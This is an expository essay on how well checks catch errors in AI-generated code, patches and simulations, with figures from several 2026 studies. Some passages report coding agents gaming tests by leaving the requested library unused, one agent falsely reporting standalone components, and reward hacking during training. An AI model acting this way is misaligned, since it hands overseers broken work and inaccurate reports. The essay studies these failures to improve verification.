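The false-pass rate (f) shows how well a check catches a generator's errors, and the residual error rate (r) shows how far to trust the outputs that pass. Authors often give both rates the same name. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) defines its "false-positive rate" as the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass all tests, which is f. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a "false-positive rate" of 1.85%, which is a form of r, as experts rejected 4 of 216 patches that had passed the tests.

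Touchstone's "false-accept rate" is also r, the share of passing outputs that are wrong. The 5.6% that Masood and Nofal give for intent translation therefore means that 5.6% of the translations that passed were wrong. The share of wrong translations that passed depends on p, the share of candidates that were correct before the check. If every correct candidate passed, the check let through about 17% of the wrong ones if p was 74%, and about 53% if p was 90%. Without p, a reader can't tell whether a low r is due to a good check or to a generator that makes few errors.

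The confusion also makes two findings about stronger models appear to contradict each other. Stroebl and colleagues reported that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed their program samples and found that the false-positive rate rises with a model's ability. Both studies used the original HumanEval tests as the check and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, as a proxy for correctness. In Iyengar's analysis, the rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and this rate was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+, another set of programming problems.

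Iyengar presents this as a replication, although the two rates move in opposite directions. Stroebl and colleagues took the programs that passed and counted how many were wrong, while Iyengar took the wrong programs and counted how many passed. Both results can hold at once, as two invented generators show:

- **Weak generator, p = 0.2 and f = 0.05.** Of 1,000 programs, 200 are correct and 800 are wrong. The tests pass 40 of the wrong ones, so 40 of the 240 passing programs, or 17%, are wrong.
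- **Strong generator, p = 0.9 and f = 0.31.** Of 1,000 programs, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. The tests pass 31 of the wrong ones, so 31 of the 931 passing programs, or 3%, are wrong.

The strong generator's errors are six times as likely to pass, but it makes an eighth as many errors and more than four times as many correct programs, so a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. In general, the residual error rate r falls if the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), grow by a larger factor than f does. Here the odds grow 36-fold and f about sixfold. If f grew by a larger factor than the odds, the more accurate generator would have the higher residual error rate.

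### Why better generators get more errors past the same check

A check's false-pass rate depends on which mistakes the generator makes. The end-moment test for the beam catches fixed ends but misses a wrong span. Suppose a weak generator gets the supports wrong on 30 beams in 100 and the span wrong on 10 others. Then f, the share of wrong answers that pass, is 10/40, or 25%, and r, the share of passing answers that are wrong, is 10/70, or 14%. A newer model always gets the supports right and misreads the span on only 5 beams in 100, so f rises to 100% and r falls to 5%. The passing answers are more reliable because the newer model misreads fewer spans, and the check no longer rejects anything.

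Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed a similar shift in *Variation in Verification*, where language models judged other models' answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The stronger generators made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and more often carried an early mistake consistently through to the end. Consistency may mislead a language-model judge more easily than it affects a deterministic test, so the drop may not be the same size for necessary-condition checks. The explanation probably still applies, because these checks are also best at finding surface errors.

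Some checks return a score, so the team can adjust the threshold for passing. Iyengar compared 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on the output of a weaker and a stronger Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers, about what chance would give. A unit test returns only pass or fail, so it has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar advises measuring a check's error rates again whenever the generator changes.

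### Measurements on newer models

The code generators in Iyengar's comparison all date from 2024 or earlier. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 29 models, including several from late 2025, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch for each issue, and the patch counts as working if it passes tests taken from the project. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests and ran them on the patches that had passed.

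The pass rates on the original and stronger tests give both error rates, provided that the stronger tests are right and that every correct patch also passed the original ones. GPT-5, for example, passed the original tests on 65.0% of the tasks and the stronger ones on 48.6%, so 16.4% of its attempts were wrong but passed the original tests. These are 25% of the patches that passed the original tests (r) and 32% of the wrong attempts (f), which were 51.4% of the total.

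| Model | Correct under the stronger tests | False-pass rate f | Residual error rate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.6% | 2.5% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 16.8% | 7.7% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 48.6% | 32% | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 58.0% | 39% | 22% |

Here f rises as steeply as it does on HumanEval+, but r barely improves. From the top row to the bottom, the odds of a correct patch grow 23-fold and f grows 15-fold, so their effects on r nearly cancel. For all 29 models r lies between 21% and 35%, and gpt-oss-120b, which solved 20% of the tasks, has about the same residual error rate as Claude 4.5 Opus. On this benchmark, a team that switched to a much better model would get many more passing patches, but each would be only slightly more likely to be correct.

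In one task, the patch had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The project's test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text passed, though they would fail on a numeric one. A model can make this mistake only if the rest of its patch is nearly right. In a sample of 100 patches that only the stronger tests rejected, Yu and colleagues classed 35 as incomplete fixes of this general kind and 47 as logic errors.

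These values of r depend on how thoroughly someone looked for errors. An earlier tool, UTBoost, rejected 105 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or about 1%. Yu and colleagues' tests rejected 2,184 of the same patches, or 20%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote tests aimed at each patch and rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed. Some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable, since tests can wrongly require details of the reference solution. Yu and colleagues had to correct such tests for 53 of the 500 tasks.

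*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G, 2026) shows the same pattern in a small engineering sample with models from 2026. Four models each made 39 attempts to write code for mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. An attempt counts as passing here if the code built a valid solid and the model declared the part finished. The models declared the part finished in all but 3 of the 156 attempts. Measurements of the finished part then determined whether it met the description. The counts below are calculated from the published success rates.

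| Model | Wrong parts that passed (f) | Passing parts that were wrong (r) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 7 of 25 | 7 of 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 of 21 | 8 of 26 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 3 of 6 | 3 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 39 |

Most of the weaker models' errors stopped the code from producing a solid, so the check caught them. Sonnet 4.6 produced a valid solid every time, and the check rejected none of its parts. The exact percentages mean little where they are based on only four or six wrong parts. One task with an ambiguous description accounts for 6 of the 22 wrong parts that passed. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. If the trend continues, checks of form and execution will catch an even smaller share of those models' errors.

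### When the check also rejects correct artefacts

So far t has been 1. For a check that sometimes rejects correct work, it helps to write the formula as odds:

odds of correct after a pass = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

If a generator produces correct artefacts with probability p = 0.8, the odds that an artefact is correct are 4 to 1 before any check. Passing a check that accepts every correct artefact (t = 1) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3) raises the odds to about 13 to 1. If the check accepts only 60% of correct artefacts (t = 0.6), the odds rise to 8 to 1. If t equals f, the odds stay at 4 to 1, so a pass is no evidence of correctness even when the check rejects most wrong artefacts.

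A value of t slightly below 1 mainly affects the rejections. With p = 0.95, f = 0.3 and t = 0.96, the check rejects 35 of the 50 wrong artefacts and 38 of the 950 correct ones in a batch of 1,000. The residual error rate is still 1.6%, but more than half of the rejections are false alarms. With t and f fixed, that share rises as the generator improves.

Software tests are often not necessary conditions for correctness, because they reject some correct programs. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as having tests that are too strict. On the flagged tasks in that benchmark and a harder one, 61% of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests passed relaxed versions of them. Some of those patches may still be wrong because, according to the paper, relaxing a test can also let errors through.

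### What several checks are worth together

Suppose a team has three checks, each with f = 0.2, and accepts only artefacts that pass all of them. If their misses are independent, the combined false-pass rate is

F = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

so 0.8% of wrong artefacts get through. If all three miss the same artefacts, F is 20%, and two of the checks are redundant. For a generator with p = 0.8, the residual error rate is 0.2% in one case and 4.8% in the other. F can never exceed the smallest of the individual rates, but it can be lower than independence implies. The beam's curvature and end-moment tests, which are sufficient together, have F = 0.

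Independence is a poor default, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose a tenth of the wrong artefacts contain a misreading of the request that none of the checks can detect. Each check misses one in nine of the other errors, independently of the other checks. Each then has f = 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, as before, but

F = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101.

A fourth check of the same kind would reduce this only to about 0.100, and adding more would never bring it below 0.1. The team can't distinguish these checks from three independent ones by measuring each separately. It has to run them together on the same wrong artefacts. Equivalently, it can measure what share of the errors that survive the first check also survive the second, and multiply by that share instead of the second check's own f.

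Iyengar's data on language-model judges show how often checks can miss the same error. On a set of mathematics problems, a judge picked at random from eight accepted a wrong answer about 51% of the time. If the judges' misses were independent, six or more of them would accept the same wrong answer about 15% of the time. They did so for a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Judges trained on similar text may well miss more of the same errors than a unit check and a solver do, so this result is a reason for caution about combining similar checks, not an estimate of how often dissimilar ones miss the same error.

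Adding checks helps when they catch errors that the existing checks miss. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, extra tests cut the average false-pass rate from 8.27% to 2.11%. They raised it for no problem, because an added test can't make a failing solution pass. But for 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests, the tests also rejected some solutions known to be correct, which lowered t, the share of correct solutions that pass.

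Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that tests written to reject plausible but wrong patches are a useful addition. Their first batch of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests aimed at relevant lines of code that no earlier test had run raised the total to 198. The team then had a model write plausible but wrong patches, kept those that passed every test so far, and wrote further tests to reject them, which raised the total to 251.

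## Retrying and repairing until the check passes

When an artefact fails a check, the easiest response is to have the generator produce another one. A workflow can repeat this until an artefact passes, so retries raise the share of tasks that end with an accepted artefact. But on any given task, they don't make the accepted artefact more likely to be correct.

Take one task and suppose that the attempts at it are independent. Let s be the chance that an attempt passes the check, and a the chance that it passes and is correct. With accuracy p, a pass rate of t for correct artefacts and a false-pass rate of f, a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p). The workflow accepts the first artefact that passes. To accept a correct one on attempt k, it must first reject k − 1 artefacts, which gives a probability of (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding these probabilities over N attempts gives the chance of ending with a correct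 artefact:

S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, a/s, is the chance that a passing artefact is correct, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that at least one of the N attempts passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts therefore can't raise S above a/s.

With p = 0.8, t = 1 and f = 0.3, the chance of success is 80% after one attempt, 91.2% after two and 92.8% after three. More retries can't raise it above 93.0%, which leaves a residual error rate of 7%.

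Retries do help when a check rejects some correct artefacts, because the generator can produce another correct one after a wrong rejection. If t falls to 0.6 in this example, a single attempt succeeds only 48% of the time, but the ceiling is still 89%. Retries don't help if the check rejects every correct artefact, as the symmetry test did for the off-centre load. In that case a is zero, and the workflow rejects correct artefacts until a wrong one passes. The result is the same if the check is sound but the generator makes the same mistake on every attempt.

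### Hard tasks use most of the retries

Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a team has 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. The generator gets each easy task right 90% of the time and each hard task right 5% of the time. The check passes every correct artefact and 30% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed per task | Accepted | Correct | Wrong | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
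| 1 | 1,265 | 950 | 315 | 25% |
| 2 | 1,553 | 1,046 | 507 | 33% |
| 3 | 1,706 | 1,073 | 633 | 37% |
| 5 | 1,870 | 1,098 | 772 | 41% |
| Unlimited | 2,000 | 1,117 | 883 | 44% |

With one attempt, the workflow accepts an artefact for 63% of the tasks, and a quarter of these artefacts are wrong. With unlimited retries, it accepts one for every task, and 44% are wrong. The ceiling stays at 97% for easy tasks and 15% for hard ones. But nearly all the easy tasks pass on the first attempt, leaving 70 easy tasks and 665 hard ones, and the hard tasks account for about 96% of all retries. The retries add 167 correct artefacts and 568 wrong ones.

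The number of attempts is therefore evidence of whether an accepted artefact is correct. In this workload, an artefact that passes on the first attempt has a 75% chance of being correct, compared with 33% on the second attempt and 17% on the third. A workflow that hands over only the final artefact discards this information, although logging the count would take almost no effort.

### How many attempts are worth making

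Whether a retry is worthwhile depends on how much harm accepting a wrong artefact does. In the workload above, the second attempt adds 96 correct artefacts and 192 wrong ones, so the team should stop after the first attempt if each wrong artefact cancels the benefit of one correct one. If each wrong artefact cancels the benefit of four, even the first attempt does more harm than good. The team could still benefit from using the generator on the easy tasks alone, if it could identify them beforehand.

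Stroebl and colleagues appear to have been the first to state this limit for language models, in 2024. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and mostly 50 on MBPP, and judged correctness by the larger test sets. They used the results to estimate how accurate each model would be with unlimited attempts. Many of the weaker models would still be less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

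They also looked for the best number of attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and a problem with no passing program scored zero. Attempts carried no penalty of their own. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

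The cause was again the mix of easy and hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues' estimates for Llama 3.1 8B imply that the share of accepted programs that are wrong would rise from 16% after one attempt per problem to 28% after unlimited attempts. This share climbed steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama family, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. The ceiling follows from the algebra and applies to any generator, but a team has to find the best number of attempts for its own generator and tasks.

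In Iyengar's method, a team runs the generator on a small set of tasks with known answers, typically 8 to 64 times each, and estimates how accuracy and the check's error rates vary between tasks. A planning program then uses the formula for S to choose the models, the number of attempts and the strictness of the check within a budget. On new tasks, its plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

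The pilot has to measure each task separately because averages can mislead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average solve rate on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark was 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the expected share is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

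Iyengar derives the formula for a workflow that generates all N candidates and picks one at random from those that pass. Since the candidates come in random order, the workflow can stop at the first one that passes and do equally well. In simulations on competition programming problems, stopping early saved 5–25% of the budget with almost no loss of success. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised success by only 0.56 points on average, because no model ever solved most of the problems.

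Iyengar counts a task with no accepted answer as a failure, just like a task with a wrong one. Under this scoring, another attempt at an unsolved task can never reduce success, and a strict check may look harmful. For example, with one attempt per software issue, filtering patches through a language-model judge lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt. The planner therefore omitted the filter in that case. A team that would rather have no patch than a wrong one should add a penalty for accepting wrong answers before using such a plan, as Stroebl and colleagues did in their analysis.

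The formula also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. Near-identical answers break this assumption, and Iyengar warns that they may bias the plans, especially when N is large.

### When the generator sees the verdict

In the retries described so far, which researchers call resampling, the generator receives the same request each time, with no information about earlier failures. Many workflows instead return the rejected artefact with the check's verdict and ask the generator to repair it. This can save many attempts, as it did when AeroTherm-GPT traced a failed simulation to a wrong conductivity.

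A repair can get an output past a check without correcting the underlying error. Suppose a check rejects the calculation that treated the beam's ends as fixed, and reports that the moment at a pinned support is not zero. The generator may recalculate the whole beam with the right supports, or it may change only the end values and leave the maximum moment at 36 kN·m. Both versions pass the end-moment check. The generator need not intend to deceive, because both versions fix the reported failure.

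In the previous section's batch of 1,000 calculations, the check passes 800 correct artefacts and 60 wrong ones and rejects 140. If repair gets all 140 to pass but only 100 of them become correct, the workflow accepts 1,000 artefacts, of which 100 are wrong. The residual error rate rises from 7% to 10%, even though the pass rate is now 100%. At least 93% of the repaired artefacts would have to be correct to keep the residual error rate from rising.

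The formula for S no longer applies, since a and s change with every repair. The false-pass rate on first drafts also doesn't indicate how many repaired artefacts are wrong. A team has to measure that number separately, with a test whose results are never given to the generator.

Tests often leave plenty of room for incorrect repairs to pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for incorrect patches that would pass a project's tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. An ordinary coding agent isn't told to look for such patches, so these figures describe the gaps in the tests, not how often an agent's incorrect repairs pass.

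### Coding agents with tests they can run

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) compared what coding agents deliver with and without access to a check. The agents received a working data table written in the web framework React and had to rebuild it as a library of reusable parts in Angular, another framework. The check consisted of 222 tests of the table's behaviour in a browser. The original table passed all of them, and any correct rebuild would too, so passing each test is a necessary condition for correctness. Because a library displays nothing by itself, the tests ran on a small demonstration application that was supposed to use it.

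The study covered 18 runs, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5, both running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests, and Ma and colleagues tested the finished libraries themselves. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests as often as they liked. They saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

Ma and colleagues then inspected four functions of the table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the grid. For each, they checked whether the demonstration called the library or contained its own copy of the behaviour.

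| Runs | Number | Tests passed (of 222) | Runs with a function missing from the library or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, ran the tests | 6 | 222 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, ran the tests | 5 | 221–222 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, had access but never ran the tests | 1 | 161 | 0 |

Agents with access to the tests got almost all of the on-screen behaviour right, while agents without access delivered real libraries that got 33 to 74 behaviours wrong. However, in 7 of the 11 runs that used the tests, part of the requested library was missing or had no effect. One run produced no library, only a single application file of 1,758 lines.

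To confirm that the code was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced library functions with empty ones and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run, 12 of the 29 failed because its demonstration depended on the library. Both runs had the same original score on the 222 tests, so that score did not show whether the demonstration used the library.

Clear instructions did not fully prevent the problem. Every agent was told to build reusable parts rather than a single demonstration. In half of the runs with test access, the instructions also described the tests as a development aid rather than the goal. With that added instruction, all three Claude runs produced intact libraries, but both GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests still bypassed theirs. The agents' own reports could not replace inspection either. The agent that wrote the single-file application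 reported that it had implemented standalone table components.

Some losses were smaller. None of the six Claude runs with access to the tests produced its own test files or the file needed to publish the package, even when the library worked. All three Claude libraries built without access included both, with 10 or 11 test files each.

This is a small study of one task and two agents, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. Its controls strengthen the evidence, because the tests required nothing that the client did not want and the agents could not read the test code. The failure arose because the tests did not cover the requirement about where the functionality should be implemented. A second check that disables each library function and requires some tests to fail would have covered it.

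### Requirements outside the tests

Agents also miss untested requirements when they never see the tests. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 303 repair tasks in 75 open-source Python projects. Each task combines a fault with a further requirement modelled on reviewers' requests in real projects. In one task, the program must raise an error for an unsupported data type, and the message must name the type. One hidden test checks for the error, and another checks the message.

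Four models received the description of the fault and the extra requirement. They produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, and 221 of these (34.3%) violated the requirement. The share was 29.5% for GPT-5.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4o-mini, though only 28 of GPT-4o-mini's patches passed the tests.

These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary patches fail review, because He and colleagues kept a task only if a natural repair could pass the functional tests and still break the requirement.

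The figures show that retries would achieve little there. GPT-5.5 passed the functional tests on 74.9% of the tasks and met both requirements on 52.8%. If all the tasks were alike, unlimited retries against the functional tests would raise the share meeting both requirements to 52.8/74.9, or 70.5%. The true limit is probably lower, since retries would go mainly to the harder tasks.

When He and colleagues stated the requirement in the instructions, the share of GPT-5.5's patches that passed both tests rose from 41.3% to 52.8%. For GPT-5.4-mini, that share rose from 36.3% to 39.6%, but the share that passed the functional tests fell from 71.6% to 61.7%. A team that measured only the functional pass rate would conclude that the fuller instructions had made GPT-5.4-mini worse. Each model attempted each task once per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

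### Relaxing the check after repeated failures

A loop that never succeeds wastes money, so designers look for ways to end it. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents turn open-ended engineering problems, such as scheduling power stations, into optimisation models and solve them. One agent, the verifier, compares each model with the original problem. Its instructions are to relax its standards after more than five consecutive rejections and to reject only fundamental errors after more than eight.

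Even the verifier's ordinary instructions are lenient. They tell it to accept a model by default unless the model contains a catastrophic error, and to welcome the removal of strict constraints if an earlier version had no solution. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description elsewhere of a verifier that disallows arbitrary deletion of hard constraints.

Such a rule raises the false-pass rate for the tasks the generator most often gets wrong. In the mixed workload above, about 86 of the 2,000 tasks would still have no accepted artefact after six attempts, and nearly all of these would be hard tasks. If their false-pass rate then rose from 30% to 60%, the chance that an accepted artefact was correct would fall from 15% to 8%.

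The rule makes more sense for EngiAgent than for a necessary-condition check. EngiAgent's verifier is itself a language model and can be wrong, so a long run of rejections may mean that it keeps rejecting a correct model. If a condition is truly necessary, even a hundred rejections are no reason to accept the next artefact. Engineers who suspect the condition is not necessary should examine it rather than let the workflow loosen it automatically.

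The published results give no sign that the rule did much damage. Across 53 problems and three language models, EngiAgent produced 105 numerical solutions. Executable checks and human experts found 101 of them feasible, meaning they agreed with the data and broke no mandatory constraint. Removing the verifier altogether caused a large drop in feasibility. But these totals don't separate the solutions accepted under relaxed standards from the rest, and a feasible solution may still be far from the best one.

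A workflow can also end the loop without lowering the standard. It can stop after a fixed number of failures and report that it has no answer, or pass the task on, as Masood and Nofal's Touchstone does when it sends requests to a larger model.

### Training on the check's verdicts

Developers also use checks to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several answers to a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers like those marked right more likely. Unlike a repair loop, which changes one artefact to satisfy the check, training changes the model itself and so affects every later task.

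Some evidence suggests that training tolerates a poor checker. *Rate or Fate?*, a study of programming tasks, models the effect of random errors with the quantity

J = t − f,

the difference between the pass rates of correct and wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that errors only slow learning while J is positive, and that learning reverses when J is negative. Its experiments with artificial errors reproduced the boundary at zero. A necessary-condition check has t = 1, so J is positive unless the check passes everything.

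*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for wrong verdicts. The trained model's score on unit tests peaked at 0.892 when verdicts were wrong 5% of the time for both correct and wrong programs, and at 0.869 when they were wrong 30% of the time for both. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The errors in these experiments were random, but a deterministic check passes the same wrong artefact every time, so a model can learn to produce it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this consistency matters more than how often the checker errs. In one controlled study that they review, the checker wrongly accepted any answer with a certain easily added feature. Training against it reduced the model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the work gets worse. In another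 study, a deterministic checker for logic puzzles tested only the predicted labels, not the rule behind them. From about step 250 of training, the score and the true performance diverged.

A systematic gap has this effect only if the model comes across the weakness often enough to learn it. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which incomplete unit tests raised the training score by 8.37 points while accuracy on separate tests hardly changed, so the incomplete tests overstated the model's progress without making it worse.

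Some developers instead train on answers that pass the check. This has the same problem as retrying on hard tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also derives that passing answers are more often wrong on these tasks. A developer who keeps sampling answers to each hard problem until one passes will therefore add many wrong answers to the training data.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. They propose auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In experiments with simplified decision problems and a language model, auditing only some of the answers reduced the accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

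## Models that run but describe the wrong problem

When a simulation runs to completion, the solver has solved a set of equations, but not necessarily the ones the engineer intended. Suppose an engineer wants the heat flow through a metal slab 0.1 m thick, with one face at 400 K and the other at 300 K. If the metal's conductivity is 30 W/(m·K), the answer is 30 × 100/0.1 = 30,000 watts per square metre. If the language model writes a conductivity of 1 instead, the solver still converges but gives 1,000. A plot of the temperature won't reveal the mistake, because the temperature falls in a straight line from 400 to 300 K whatever the conductivity is.

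Optimisation solvers give a similarly limited assurance. An "optimal" result means that no other plan does better under the goal and limits in the file. A solver can report one even if the file leaves out half of the client's limits.

To find out how many wrong inputs run, someone has to work out which problem each input describes.

### Reading the equations from an input file

MOOSE, an open-source program for physical simulation, makes this easier than most. Its input file is a list of objects, and each object adds a known term to the equations. In a heat problem, one object adds conduction and another adds a heat source, while others set the conditions at the boundaries. MOOSE then looks for a field u (here the temperature) that satisfies

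R(u; ψ) = Σ r_k(u; ψ) + Σ r_b(u; ψ) = 0

for every test function ψ, a weighting function that the method uses to turn the equations into integrals. Each r_k is the contribution of an object inside the material, and each r_b that of an object on its boundary. Because the contributions simply add up, a program can reconstruct the equations from the list without solving anything.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* uses this property in MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests covering heat conduction, flow through porous rock, elastic and plastic deformation, and phase separation. The requests describe the physics in engineering language and never name a MOOSE object. Each comes with a reference input file written by an expert.

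The verifier looks up every object of the generated input in a table of known terms and records the term's coefficient, the variables it links and the region where it applies. It also records the boundary and initial conditions, the domain size, the time interval and whether the problem changes over time. It then removes differences that have no physical meaning, for example by merging two conduction terms with coefficients of 10 and 20 in the same region into one term with a coefficient of 30. Finally, it compares each item with its counterpart in the reference, allowing most numbers to differ by up to one part in a million.

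An item is satisfied if it agrees with the reference, and violated if it differs from the reference or appears in only one of the two files. It is unresolved if the verifier can't determine whether they agree, for instance because a coefficient comes from a table of values or because two formulas are written differently. One violated item makes the whole input a violation. An input counts as satisfied only if every item agrees and the verifier could interpret everything in both files.

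### How many runnable inputs were wrong

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each wrote one input per request, in a single call. In a second experiment, several models, including newer ones, first wrote their interpretation of the request in a structured form and then wrote the input.

| Model | Wrote its reading first | Inputs that ran (of 220) | Violated | Unresolved | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
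| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 145 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 112 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | no | 91 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 132 | 75 (57%) | 18 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | yes | 143 | 97 (68%) | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | yes | 133 | 40 (30%) | 18 | 75 |

The percentages are residual error rates for a workflow that accepts every input that runs. If some of the unresolved inputs were wrong, the rates would be higher, up to 59% for Sonnet 4.6 and 74% for GPT-6 Sol. Of Sonnet 4.6's 134 inputs that either failed to run or contained a violation, execution stopped 75 and let through 59, a false-pass rate of 44%.

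"Ran" also includes inputs that started a solve and failed later. Among the inputs from the first three rows that ran to completion, 39–56% had a violation, which is nearly the same share.

Writing down the specification first made little difference to GPT-5.4, whose rate was 59% without it and 57% with it. The difference between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra is much larger, so a newer model may or may not be better at this task. The OpenAI models ran with reasoning mode off, and every model had one attempt and no documentation. An agent with more time and better tools would probably make fewer of these errors, but the experiment doesn't measure how many fewer.

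Of the 180 runnable inputs with violations from the first experiment, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 had a wrong boundary condition, 30 had a missing, extra or wrong term, and 24 had a wrong initial condition. Some had more than one of these errors. Only seven differed from the reference solely in the domain or the time interval. In the second experiment, one of GPT-5.4's inputs had the same error as the slab example, a coefficient of 1 where the model had interpreted the request as requiring 30.

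A wrong equation can still give the right answer, so the researchers also solved the generated inputs for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the expert's solution. They measured the error at fixed sample points as

‖u − u_ref‖ / ‖u_ref‖,

which is 1 if the computed field is zero everywhere and 2 if it has the wrong sign. Of 63 comparable outputs with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1%, and the median error was 1.93. Of 48 outputs that satisfied every check, 6 were off by more than 1%, and the median error was 0.000037. These figures cover fewer than half of the 294 inputs, because many of the others failed, used a different domain or could not be matched to the reference fields.

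### Testing the verifier

Since all these counts depend on the verifier, the researchers tested it on altered copies of the expert inputs. Some alterations, such as renaming a variable, reordering the file or splitting one term into two, preserved the physics. The verifier's result stayed the same for all 962 of these. A simpler program that compared the files object by object wrongly flagged 742 of them.

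Other alterations changed the physics, for example by doubling a coefficient, deleting a term or replacing a boundary condition. The verifier accepted none of these 1,313 inputs. It flagged 1,286 as violations, marked 9 as unresolved and could not reconstruct an equation for the other 18. Running a sample in MOOSE confirmed that the alterations were of the intended kind. All 77 harmless alterations left the solution unchanged, and 75 of 80 comparable harmful ones changed it.

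This is good evidence that the verifier handles the differences its designers thought of, but a model may find an equivalent formulation that they did not. One generated input described the stretching of an elastic bar as a diffusion problem, which has the same mathematics in one dimension, and the verifier flagged it even though the solution was right. A violation is therefore strong evidence of an error, but not quite proof. The verifier also cannot detect a mistake in the expert's reference. The researchers had to correct 38 terms in 34 of the 220 references before producing the final results.

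### Repairing an input against the wrong specification

A report that lists a missing term or a wrong coefficient should be better feedback than the log of a successful run. To test this, the researchers gave each model its own initial input and asked the model to repair it once. The model also received an instruction to check its work, the log from running the input, or the verifier's report. They scored each repaired input from 0 to 1 by the weighted share of items that satisfied the expert reference.

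In normal use there is no expert specification, so the verifier has to compare the input with the model's own interpretation of the request. The table shows the scores after a repair when the verifier used that interpretation and when it used the expert's specification.

| Model | Own reading: self-check | Own reading: report | Expert specification: self-check | Expert specification: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
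| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.763 | 0.715 | 0.823 | 0.841 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.816 | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.911 |

The report worked better than the self-check for all four models with the expert's specification. With the model's own reading, it worked worse than the self-check for three of them and left their inputs less accurate than they were before the repair.

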